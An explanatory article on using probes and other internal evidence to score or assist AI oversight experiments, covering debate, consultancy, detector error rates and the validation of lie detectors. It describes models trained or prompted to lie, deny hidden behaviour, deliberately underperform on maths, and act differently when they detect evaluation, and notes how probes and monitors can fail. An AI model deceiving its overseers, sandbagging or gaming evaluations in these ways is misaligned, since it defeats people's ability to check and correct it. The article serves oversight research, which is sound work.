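# Using evidence from inside a model to score oversight experiments or to help the overseer

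## Oversight experiments and evidence from inside a model

An oversight experiment tests whether a weaker overseer, either a person or a less capable model, can supervise a stronger AI model, called the subject model. The protocol is the full procedure the overseer uses to judge the subject model's answers, including every tool the overseer may use. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, but those ratings become unreliable once raters cannot tell correct answers from ones that only look correct. Researchers in scalable oversight look for protocols that still work past that point.

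In most of these experiments, the overseer works only from text. Researchers who have the subject model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can also examine the calculations behind the text. This internal evidence, also called white-box evidence, can sometimes indicate that a model is asserting something it represents as false. Experimenters can use it to score the result after the overseer has decided, or give it to the overseer to help with the decision. If the overseer has used the evidence, it no longer provides an independent check on how well the overseer did.

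### Why the experimenters need to know the answer

Researchers care about the situation where nobody can check a model's work. They can't experiment on it directly because, without a right answer to compare against, they couldn't tell an overseer's successes from its failures. Instead, they use questions they can already answer and withhold the means of answering from the overseer alone. The overseer can be a weaker language model, a person answering exam questions outside their own training, or a person given five minutes with a story that normally takes at least fifteen to read.

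Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) gave this approach its standard form, which she called sandwiching. Experimenters choose a task on which the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people, and look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. Her running example is medical advice, where a model may have absorbed more research than most people ever read and still give poor answers. One commenter said that training should involve neither the experts nor any data from them, and Cotra replied that she should have stressed this more as a major goal. The separation matters because a technique that depends on expert help would stop working once the model slightly overtakes the best humans. Cotra sees no particular reason for a technique to fail at that point if it works for several groups at different levels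 of ability and nobody has built the experts' knowledge into the tools.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into an experimental design and ran a first version of it. The design bars the non-expert participants from taking any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. The experts take part only at the end of a cycle, once the participants are convinced that the model performs well. They then compare the result with what a model achieves under the experts' own careful supervision. Researchers can revise the technique afterwards and run another cycle, so expert feedback reaches whoever designs the next attempt. The eventual aim is a technique that works on the first attempt, without such feedback.

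The experiment they ran is looser. An answer key replaces the experts, which is reasonable for multiple-choice questions. A bigger problem is that the interface showed participants the correct answer after each question. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from sandwiching, but argue that the questions vary too much for participants to learn anything about the material that would help with later ones. Their data fit this argument, since accuracy with the model's help rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work. So showing the answers probably didn't inflate the scores much. But it removed one of the hard parts of the problem, because participants without feedback would have had to work out for themselves which ways of questioning the model they could rely on.

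They also excluded the strongest participant on each task, two people out of ten. These two scored 84% and 89% without help, while the others scored 57% and 49%. The exclusion makes sense because someone who already outperforms the model isn't a weaker overseer, but it also makes it harder to observe cases where the model's help adds nothing.

With those caveats, the remaining participants scored 57.2% alone on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and 75.4% when they could chat with the model, while the model's best score by itself was 65.6%. On QuALITY, a reading test with a five-minute limit, participants scored 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the model, and the model's best score was 66.9%. Human experts are estimated to score 90% on MMLU and 93.5% on QuALITY, so participants with the model closed more than half of the gap to the experts on both tests. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive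 Oversight* (2026) still uses this design. In it, non-experts direct a model's software work, and the expert evaluator takes no part in generating the output.

### Debate, consultancy and the judge's accuracy

Participants in that first experiment chatted with the model. Much of the later work compares two more structured protocols. In both, the overseer is called the judge.

In debate, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving et al., 2018) proposed the game and based it on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would favour the honest side.

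In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it before deciding. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

In one comparison, people played every role. The debaters and consultants could read a short story that the judges could not. Judges were 84% accurate under debate and 74% accurate under consultancy. They began the debates with little idea of the right answer, since their opening estimate was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates.

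In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) scored their experiment in the usual way, mainly by the share of participants who ended up choosing the true statement. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Participants picked the statement that seemed right, read a debate between two instances of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. The share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% under debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% under consultancy. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may be a return towards chance, but its final score was still about nine points higher than the consultancy group's. Results were mixed when weaker AI models acted as judges.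 GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, prefer macro-F1 to plain accuracy because accuracy rewards a judge who defaults to one verdict. If 60% of a model's answers are correct, a judge who approves everything scores 60% without checking anything. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for the correct answers and one for the incorrect ones. Each score combines the share of that class that the judge identified with the share of the judge's verdicts for that class that were right. The judge who approves everything gets 0.75 on the correct answers and 0 on the incorrect ones, which averages to 0.375. Like accuracy, macro-F1 compares the judge's verdicts with labels that the experimenters hold and uses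 no evidence from inside the model.

### Activations and probes

A correctness label doesn't show why an answer is wrong. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of a model writing a story in which a character answers a factual question incorrectly. The model may not have the right answer, or it may have it and be writing a character who would lie. The text can be identical in both cases, although the computation that produces it differs.

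The same ambiguity affects oversight experiments. From here on, a deceptive answer is one that asserts something the subject model internally represents as false. A false answer need not be deceptive, since the model may be mistaken. Even in consultancy, where experimenters know which consultants they told to defend the wrong answer, they don't necessarily know whether a given consultant represents that answer as wrong.

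A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token has a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. A single activation usually means little to a human reader, but patterns across activations can track properties of the text or of how the model processes it.

A linear probe is a small classifier that looks for one such pattern. Write the activations at some layer as a list *h*. The probe multiplies each number in *h* by a weight of its own, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

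score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here *w* is the list of weights and w·h is the sum of the products. Researchers use logistic regression to fit *w* and *b* to examples they have already labelled honest or deceptive, so that deceptive examples score high and honest ones low. Fitting the probe does not change the subject model. A probe depends on labels both when researchers fit it and when they test it on fresh examples.

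To turn a probe's scores into yes-or-no judgments, someone has to choose a decision threshold and flag every answer that scores above it. The true positive rate is the share of deceptive answers that the probe flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest answers that it flags. For example, three deceptive answers might score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest ones 0.6 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 flags two of the three deceptive answers and one of the two honest ones. Raising the threshold to 0.65 flags the same two deceptive answers and neither honest one. Lowering it to 0.3 flags all three deceptive answers, but also flags the honest answer that scored 0.6.

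The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises a probe's performance over every possible threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, counting a tie as half. The small example has six pairs of one deceptive and one honest answer, and the deceptive answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A probe that does no better than chance gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

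Moustafa, Feser and Mai, in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), use AUROC as their main measure because it shows how well a model's internal states separate truth from lies in general, without committing to a threshold. They say a lie detector in actual use also needs a strict limit on false positives, since over-flagging penalises honest behaviour. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most deceptive runs under such a limit. Zhang, Yan and colleagues, in *AgentDecept* (2026), tested a probe for explicit false claims in the reports that AI agents give after completing everyday tasks such as returning a purchase. Its AUROC was 0.979, but a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs. Allowing 2% caught 56.8%, and allowing 5% caught all of them.

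Those percentages come from only 37 deceptive runs, so the jump from 18.9% to 100% is a jump from 7 runs to 37. The false positive rate counts single turns, while the true positive rate counts whole runs. A long honest run gives the probe many chances to raise a false alarm, so it could flag a larger share of honest runs than the quoted rate. Zhang and colleagues also ran the probe on a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts from the Gemini models from Google that wrote the reports. They therefore measured a signal in how one model processes another's text, which is useful for monitoring but is weaker evidence about what the original model represented.

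A probe can also reach a high AUROC by detecting something other than deception. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model passed 0.98 on one dataset suspiciously early, within the first 15–20% of the layers. The paper raises the possibility that the probes were detecting the system prompt, the instructions given before a conversation, and it excludes the first 30% of layers when choosing the best one. If the deceptive examples have one kind of instruction and the honest examples another, a probe can score nearly perfectly by recognising the instruction and may then fail on a model that lies without being instructed to.

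### The 1,000-answer example

The following invented example illustrates these quantities, and later sections reuse it. An advisor model, which is the subject model, gives an overseer 1,000 answers, of which 400 are deceptive and 600 are honest. We stipulate these labels as the ground truth, independent of what the overseer or the probe concludes. The experimenters have a probe that reads the advisor's activations. At the chosen threshold, it flags 320 of the 400 deceptive answers, a per-answer true positive rate of 80%, and 30 of the 600 honest ones, a per-answer false positive rate of 5%.

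| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Honest answers | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

About 91% of the flags are right (320 of 350), and about 12% of the unflagged answers are deceptive (80 of 650). Both figures depend on how common deception is, as well as on the probe. If only 40 of the 1,000 answers were deceptive, the same probe would flag 32 of them along with 48 honest ones, so most of its flags would be wrong.

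The experimenters can withhold the 350 flags until the overseer has judged all 1,000 answers, then use them as an outcome measure to see how closely its verdicts agree with the probe. Or they can give the overseer the flags as a tool before it judges, and see how well it does with the probe's help.

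## Internal evidence used to score the experiment

Internal evidence is an outcome measure if the experimenters read it only after every verdict is final, and if it has not influenced any verdict, training step or design choice. They can save the subject model's activations while it answers, as long as nobody acts on them until the verdicts are final.

The condition about design choices is the easiest to break. Suppose a team tries three sets of instructions for a debate, keeps the set that produces the fewest flags, and reports the low number of flags as a finding. No overseer saw a flag, but the team used the flags to choose which protocol to test. The team also has to choose the probe, the layer it reads and the threshold before comparing flags with verdicts. Otherwise it could pick, even unintentionally, the threshold that makes the protocol look best.

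### Mistakes and lies

An answer key already tells the experimenters which verdicts were wrong. Internal evidence can add whether the subject model misled the overseer or simply didn't know. In the 1,000-answer example, suppose the key marks 500 of the advisor's answers as wrong. Leaving the probe aside for a moment, the true breakdown is:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
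| Deceptive | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Honest | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The 120 honest wrong answers are mistakes. The 20 deceptive correct answers are attempted lies that happened to be true.

Two overseers, A and B, judge these answers separately. Each accepts all 500 correct answers and 100 of the wrong ones, so each scores 90% against the key. The 100 wrong answers that A accepts are all honest mistakes, while B accepts 20 honest mistakes and 80 lies. Both also accept the 20 deceptive answers that happened to be correct, so A accepts 20 deceptive answers in total and B accepts 100.

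A would probably make fewer errors with a better-informed advisor, but B might not, because a more capable advisor could also get better at choosing lies that B can't catch. Researchers in scalable oversight worry most about overseers in B's position, but they can't distinguish B from A by label accuracy alone.

A probe can also score answers to questions the experimenters can't answer, because they need known examples only to measure the probe's error rates. They would have to assume those error rates carry over to the harder questions.

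### Asking the model what it believes

Experimenters can also try to find out what a model believes by asking it, which doesn't require access to its weights. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) did this before running the debates in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They pointed out that if a debater believed its assigned wrong answer, it could argue as effectively as its opponent, and the experiment would be a poor test of whether lies are harder to defend.

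They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers recorded its most common answer as its belief. They then paraphrased the questions and discarded any on which at least one model was inconsistent, leaving 145 questions. The four models debated those questions in front of a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, sometimes defending their recorded beliefs and sometimes opposing them.

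All four models had higher Elo ratings, which measure skill from wins and losses, when they argued for what they had said they believed. This fits the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments by the same model on the same question, it tended to prefer the ones that went against that model's stated belief, and rated them clearer and more relevant.

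Haiku's own opinions may also explain the Elo result. When both sides argued simultaneously, Haiku's judgments on the same question agreed 84.5% of the time, even as the debaters changed. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that Haiku's prior opinions played a substantial part. If Haiku shares many opinions with the debaters, a model defending its own belief is often defending Haiku's as well, and would win more for that reason. An answer key would help separate the two effects, but subjective questions don't have one, so the researchers couldn't calculate how accurate the judge was.

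They describe their measure of beliefs as "relatively weak". Repeating and paraphrasing a question can show that a model's stance is stable, but not that the model reports it sincerely. A model that would mislead a judge might also answer a questionnaire insincerely. The models also answer the questionnaire before the debate and under different instructions, and the study gives a reason to think this matters. When the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's recorded belief and let the model choose a side, the model often switched to the side the judge would like. It may have switched only to be persuasive, but the questionnaire can't rule out that the new context changed what the model represented as right.

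A probe reads activations from the debate itself, so it could in principle help here. Its advantage depends on how well researchers have validated it, and they do much of that validation by asking models questions.

### Correcting for the probe's errors

The share of answers that a probe flags usually differs from the share that are deceptive. In the 1,000-answer example, the probe flags 35%, although 40% are deceptive. If the experimenters know how often the probe errs, they can calculate the true rate from the share flagged.

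Let *d* be the true share of deceptive answers and *f* the share that the probe flags. Write TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. Deceptive and honest answers both contribute flags, so

f = TPR × d + FPR × (1 − d)

Collecting the terms in *d* gives

f = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × d

and solving for *d* gives

d = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With the example's numbers, d = (0.35 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40, which is the stipulated rate.

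The experimenters can use the same calculation to compare the two overseers. If the probe's error rates are the same for the answers each overseer accepts, it flags 45 (7.5%) of the 600 that A accepts and 105 (17.5%) of the 600 that B accepts. The correction gives 20 deceptive answers (3.3%) for A and 100 (16.7%) for B. They get these totals without knowing which answers are deceptive.

Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Researchers have recently applied it to language models that grade other models' answers, for example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). The formula only makes sense for a detector that does better than chance, meaning its TPR is higher than its FPR.

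The formula divides by TPR − FPR, so an error in the flagged share changes the estimate more when the probe is closer to chance. For the example's probe, a one-point error moves the estimate by about 1.3 points. For a probe with a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 20%, the same error moves it by ten points. A weak probe can even produce impossible estimates, such as a negative rate of deception when the flagged share happens to fall below the FPR.

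The error rates are estimates. If the experimenters knew them exactly, 1,000 answers would be enough to estimate the true rate to within about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence. If they had measured the error rates on only 100 known lies and 100 known honest answers, the margin would widen to about 7 points. Many experiments compare protocols that differ by less than that, so the number of known examples can limit the experiment as much as the number of answers does.

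### When error rates differ between protocols

The correction also assumes that the probe's error rates are the same everywhere the experimenters use it. That assumption is much riskier in a comparison.

Suppose the experimenters measured the probe's error rates under consultancy and want to know whether debate makes the advisor more honest. Suppose also that debate has no effect, so 400 of 1,000 answers are deceptive under either protocol. But under debate the probe wrongly flags 15% of the honest answers instead of 5%, perhaps because an honest debater spends much of its turn describing its opponent's false claims. The probe still flags 320 of the deceptive answers, plus 90 honest ones, for a total of 410, or 41% of all answers.

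If the experimenters keep using the old FPR, they get (0.41 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.48 and would wrongly report that debate raised deception from 40% to 48%. With the right FPR for debate, they would get (0.41 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15) = 0.26 / 0.65 = 0.40.

The same mistake can make an improvement look like a failure. If debate had actually cut deception to 35%, the probe would flag about 38% of the answers, and applying the old error rates would give an estimate of about 44%. Collecting more answers would only narrow the range of uncertainty around the wrong number.

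Within a single protocol, the probe's error rates can also differ between the answers the overseer accepts and those it rejects, and the overall rates hide this. Suppose the probe tends to miss the same lies that overseer B misses. It catches only 50 of the 100 deceptive answers that B accepted, but 270 of the 300 that B rejected, so its measured TPR is still 80% (320 of 400). Among the 600 accepted answers, it flags the 50 lies and 25 honest answers, or 12.5%, and the correction gives 10%. The experimenters conclude that 60 deceptive answers got past B, when the true number is 100. This seems realistic, because a lie that the advisor tells fluently and without much sign of conflict might be harder to detect from both the text and the activations.

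The best evidence on how serious this problem can get concerns language models that grade answers, but the same arithmetic applies to probes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when researchers measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them across the models they are comparing. It measures a grader's quality with Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. In the simulations, one model was truly 5 percentage points more accurate than the other, and the grader had a J of 0.3 for the less accurate one. Once J differed by 0.3 between the two models, correcting with the shared error rates gave a worse estimate of the difference in accuracy than no correction.

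Fiedler also found this on real exam questions. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On the biology questions, the grader, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. In one of the case study's comparisons, the shared correction ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. On mathematics, the grader's J differed less between the two models, and the estimates were more reliable.

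The obvious fix is to measure the error rates separately under each protocol. For a deception probe, this means collecting answers known to be deceptive and answers known to be honest from both debates and consultancies. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each condition, along with the uncertainty in the difference. He treats a difference that could plausibly be zero as necessary for using the same correction across conditions, but not sufficient, because a small sample can easily miss a difference that matters.

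Researchers sometimes have no known examples from one of the groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge which pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar, and corrected the counts with the same formula. The researchers measured the model's errors only on pairs involving AI reviewers, but applied the correction to pairs of human reviewers too. They call this "a plausible but untested assumption". An oversight experiment relies on the same kind of assumption if it measures its probe's errors under one protocol and applies the result to another.

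### Checking the detectors

To measure a probe's true positive rate, researchers need answers they know to be deceptive, so they need some other way to establish what the model represents. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a large comparison of lie detectors done at the UK's AI Security Institute, centres on this problem.

Many earlier tests used model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a particular flaw so that others can practise finding it. But such a model might not be lying. If researchers train a model to claim that the sky is green, it might come to represent the sky as green, or it might only learn to repeat the sentence. In either case, a lie detector would be right not to flag the claim, but the test would count this as a miss. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that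 most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about.

Even simple labels can be wrong. The researchers checked one existing dataset in which a model supposedly gives wrong answers to avoid helping with something harmful. Their automated check disagreed with the answer marked as correct in 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The automated check also makes mistakes, but spot checks by hand suggested that the underlying questions did contain many errors.

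To show that a model is lying, researchers have to detect the lie by some method, so their tests can only include lies that are detectable in at least some setting. Detectors may therefore look better on these lies than they would on lies that nobody can verify.

Cooney and colleagues built two kinds of test. To test prompted lying, they asked models trivia questions under 64 system prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. They kept only the questions the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which left about 5,000 samples. A correct answer under the neutral prompt suggests the model has the information, but a prompt that sets up a role could still lead it to sincerely adopt the false belief.

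For trained lying, the researchers made 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. One type assumes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Another deliberately gets maths questions wrong in English and denies doing so. They trained each model to reason about its hidden behaviour in its chain of thought, the working it writes before an answer, and to deny the behaviour in the answer. They then discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

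That check alone would be weak, because the researchers had trained the models to write that reasoning. So for two of the types, they also set tasks outside the training data that tested the belief indirectly. For example, they asked the gender models to translate a sentence into French, where some endings depend on the speaker's gender. The models used the intended gender 60% of the time on average for the older Qwen and 78% for the newer one. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. This is decent evidence that the beliefs extend beyond the training examples, though it doesn't establish what a model represents in every answer.

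The researchers then compared four detectors:

- The Apollo probe reads activations across the answer and averages the scores. It follows a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads activations at the point where the model says yes or no to the follow-up question "did you lie in the last message?"
- The unrelated-questions detector asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie, and looks for a pattern in how likely the model is to answer yes.
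- The chain-of-thought judge is another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the answer and the reasoning and rates its confidence that the subject model is lying.

Only the two probes read activations. Two of the detectors use follow-up questions, which an experimenter would need to ask after the verdict, or in a separate copy of the conversation, so that they can't affect what the overseer sees.

On prompted lying, all four detectors did better on more capable models, across 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The correlation between their performance and a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The three detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse on the trained models. The following table shows median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of honest answers that the detector doesn't flag, so guessing scores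 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The chain-of-thought judge still reached 0.82 on the trained models. But the researchers had kept only the lies that showed up in the chain of thought, which favors a detector that reads it.

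We can use these figures to judge whether the error correction would work, because it divides by TPR − FPR, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. The invented probe in the 1,000-answer example has a balanced accuracy of 0.875, so its TPR − FPR is 0.75. The same difference is 0.70 for the Apollo probe on prompted lies but only 0.04 on trained lies, where a one-point error in the flagged share would move the estimated rate of deception by 25 points. For the unrelated-questions detector it is zero, so the formula can't give an estimate.

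The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies is less discouraging and suggests that much of the problem is the threshold. The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests. A different threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy, but choosing it would require verified lies from the new setting.

Cooney and colleagues tested whether training caused the drop. They used a system prompt to make an untrained Qwen model hide its knowledge of the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector still scored about 0.5, so they fail on this kind of lie whether or not training instilled it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that training caused its drop.

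In most oversight experiments, consultants and debaters usually defend wrong answers because a prompt tells them to, so results on prompted lying are more relevant than results on trained lying. But two detectors that did well on lies about trivia did no better than chance on another kind of prompted lie. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a probe validated on prompted lies about trivia will work on a consultant defending a wrong answer about a story.

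Published error rates can also be wrong because a paper's code doesn't match its description. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues tried to reproduce this and found that the released code set the threshold from the pooled scores of individual tokens, whereas the paper described averaging the scores over each answer first. With the threshold set as described, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers on the role-playing test. Anyone who had put 96% and 1% into the correction would have used mismatched rates.

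Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, although they may still be useful alongside other auditing methods. Scoring an experiment is in some ways less demanding, because it needs an average over many answers, which a mediocre detector can provide if its error rates are known and stable. But their results suggest that current detectors' error rates aren't stable.

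### Whether internal evidence would persuade anyone

Even a well-validated measure might not persuade people outside the experiment. Ryan Greenblatt argued this in April 2025 in Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, with costly decisions in mind, such as withdrawing a model from use. Suppose a method that reads a model's internals indicates that some action would have terrible consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident, but no human can see how the action would cause them, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that the relevant people would act on this, even if the method had strong theoretical and empirical support. He thinks the evidence has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand. According to a later reply in the essay's discussion, by behaviour he mainly means a really dangerous action,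 not text about what a model would do.

He thinks internal evidence could still be useful. It could lead researchers to an input on which the model visibly misbehaves, or help people choose between interpretations of something the model has already done. It could also change the decisions of people who do trust it. He accepts that a reading of a model's internal reasoning might be enough if it also predicted the model's behaviour well.

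In an oversight experiment with an answer key, the probe mostly has the role Greenblatt allows. Anyone can check that overseer B accepted 100 wrong answers. The probe supports the further claim that most of those answers were lies, and a sceptic who rejects the probe still has to explain the wrong answers. A claim that rests only on the probe's flags is much easier to dispute. An example is the claim that one of two protocols produces less deception when overseers score the same under both.

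Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, takes nearly the opposite view. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he blames the lack of definitive evidence of deception on researchers' inability to see inside models, and says the lack of evidence makes it harder to rally support for dealing with the risk. He also argues that behaviour is an unreliable guide to deceit, since a deceitful model would behave well when doing so served its aims. He compares relying on behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

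*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalises that point. If a model can detect signs of evaluation and change its behaviour in response, then a model that always complies and one that complies only during evaluation can produce the same test results, and no finite set of such behavioural tests can tell them apart. To show that such models are possible, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model to comply when the prompt made the evaluation explicit and to behave differently when the same intent was only implicit.

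This is the strongest reason to want internal evidence, but it doesn't really answer Greenblatt. His claim is about what would persuade people, and internal evidence could fail to persuade them even if behavioural tests are inadequate. The theorem also doesn't show that internal evidence would succeed where behavioural tests fail. Cooney and colleagues verified their models' beliefs from written reasoning and from answers under neutral prompts, both of which are behaviour. They also note that a model that recognises a test of lie detectors might tell easily caught lies during it and save subtler ones for later.

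A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied to the essay more directly, with a comparison to medicine. Doctors sometimes intervene because of a pattern in a patient's brain activity, even without outward symptoms, because past cases have established what the pattern tends to mean. If a deception probe had a long record of firing when models misbehaved in ways that people could check, decision-makers might come to trust it in cases they couldn't check. Greenblatt, answering a similar suggestion in the same discussion, agreed that such a record would make internal evidence more convincing, but thought it might not help much unless it included many cases of misalignment in models that companies actually use. Oversight experiments can add verified cases to such a record, but so far these have mostly been lies that the experimenters asked for.

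## Internal evidence given to the overseer

Internal evidence is an overseer's tool if it can affect the overseer's verdict. A judge who sees a probe's score beside each answer has such a tool. So does a reviewer who never sees a score but reads only the answers a probe has flagged, because the flags determine what the reviewer reads. In both cases, the tool is part of the protocol, and the experiment measures how well the overseer does with it.

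A probe can help an overseer even if it isn't good enough to score an experiment. Scoring requires known error rates that hold across protocols, which current lie detectors mostly lack. Experimenters don't need these error rates to test whether a probe helps the overseer. If they have an answer key, they can compare the overseer's accuracy with and without the probe. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an account of the company's research plans, makes a similar distinction for interpretability, the study of how models work internally. It requires high confidence in a method when the case for a model's safety rests on it, but accepts low confidence when the method only suggests hypotheses for someone to check.

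### How the evidence reaches the overseer

The simplest option is to show a score with each answer and let the overseer decide how much weight to give it. DeepMind suggests a similar tool for a model's written reasoning, which could highlight the claims the model is least confident in so that a rater knows what to question. There is some evidence that such cues help. DeepMind cites a 2022 experiment by Ziegler and colleagues in which highlighting the words that most influenced a model led to a 35% cut in the time needed to find inputs that made it fail. DeepMind also warns that raters who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation may defer to it every time, which defeats the purpose of involving a person.

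An overseer can also use flags to decide which answers to examine more closely. DeepMind describes a chain of monitors in which one that takes little compute, such as a probe, passes suspicious cases to a slower and more reliable one. In the 1,000-answer example, reviewers would read the 350 flagged answers and accept the other 650 unread. If they recognise 90% of the lies they read, they catch 288 of the 400. If they read 350 answers chosen at random, they would see about 140 lies and catch 126. The probe therefore more than doubles the number of lies caught for the same amount of reviewing, even though no reviewer sees a score. But the probe misses 80 lies, so even perfect reviewers would catch only 320. A lower threshold would flag more of the lies, but reviewers would have to read more answers.

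Debaters could also present the evidence to the judge themselves. DeepMind proposes that two AIs debating each other could use interpretability tools to argue that the opponent is lying or misleading the judge. In an earlier version, from Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), a debater can win by showing the judge evidence of deceptive or dangerous thinking inside its opponent, and can inspect the opponent as it was at earlier points in the debate. Both are proposals rather than experiments.

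A judge in such a debate would have a harder job than one who only sees a probe's score. The debaters choose which readings to present, and the dishonest one can make accusations too. The judge has to decide, probably without understanding the tool, whether a reading is relevant and whether the accuser has described it fairly. Experimenters could test whether the readings help by also running ordinary debates on the same questions and scoring the judges' verdicts in both against an answer key. DeepMind adds that the tools would need to be somewhat resistant to manipulation, since a model trained in these debates might learn to defeat them.

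An investigator can have a set of tools and choose when to use them. In this setup, the investigator usually judges the model itself, such as whether it has a hidden aim, rather than a single answer.

### Telling apart models that give the same answers

Internal evidence might let an overseer judge a model even when its answers contain no clue. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, calls this cognition-based oversight. The overseer checks whether the model reaches its answers in the intended way, rather than whether the answers look right.

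Marks reduced the idea to a small problem. Two classifiers give the same answer on every example in the overseer's dataset. One performs the intended task, and the other follows a different rule that agrees on those examples but would give wrong answers elsewhere. The overseer has to pick the better classifier without any labelled example on which the two disagree, but may inspect the computations behind their answers. In the hard version of the problem, the overseer has no task examples from outside the dataset. In a relaxed version, the overseer can see examples on which the classifiers disagree, but not which classifier is right.

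*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) introduced a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) and used it to solve a simple case of the hard version. The task was to tell professors from nurses by their professional biographies.

1. The researchers put together an ambiguous dataset in which every professor was male and every nurse was female. A classifier could label it perfectly by going on profession or by going on gender.
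2. They used this dataset to train a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. It mostly learned gender. On a balanced set that included female professors and male nurses, its answers matched gender 87% of the time and profession only 62%.
3. They broke the activations down with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to something a person can recognise.
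4. They estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's answers on the ambiguous biographies, and kept the 67 with the largest effects.
5. They looked at the text that activated each feature and the words it promoted, and judged whether it had anything to do with the task. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women, so they marked it for removal. Another responded to words such as "RN" and "nurse", which are relevant to profession. In total, 55 of the 67 seemed to be about gender.
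6. They fixed those 55 features at zero. Accuracy on profession rose from 62% to 89%. When they also retrained the classifier on the same ambiguous biographies with the features off, it reached 93%, which matched a classifier trained on balanced data.

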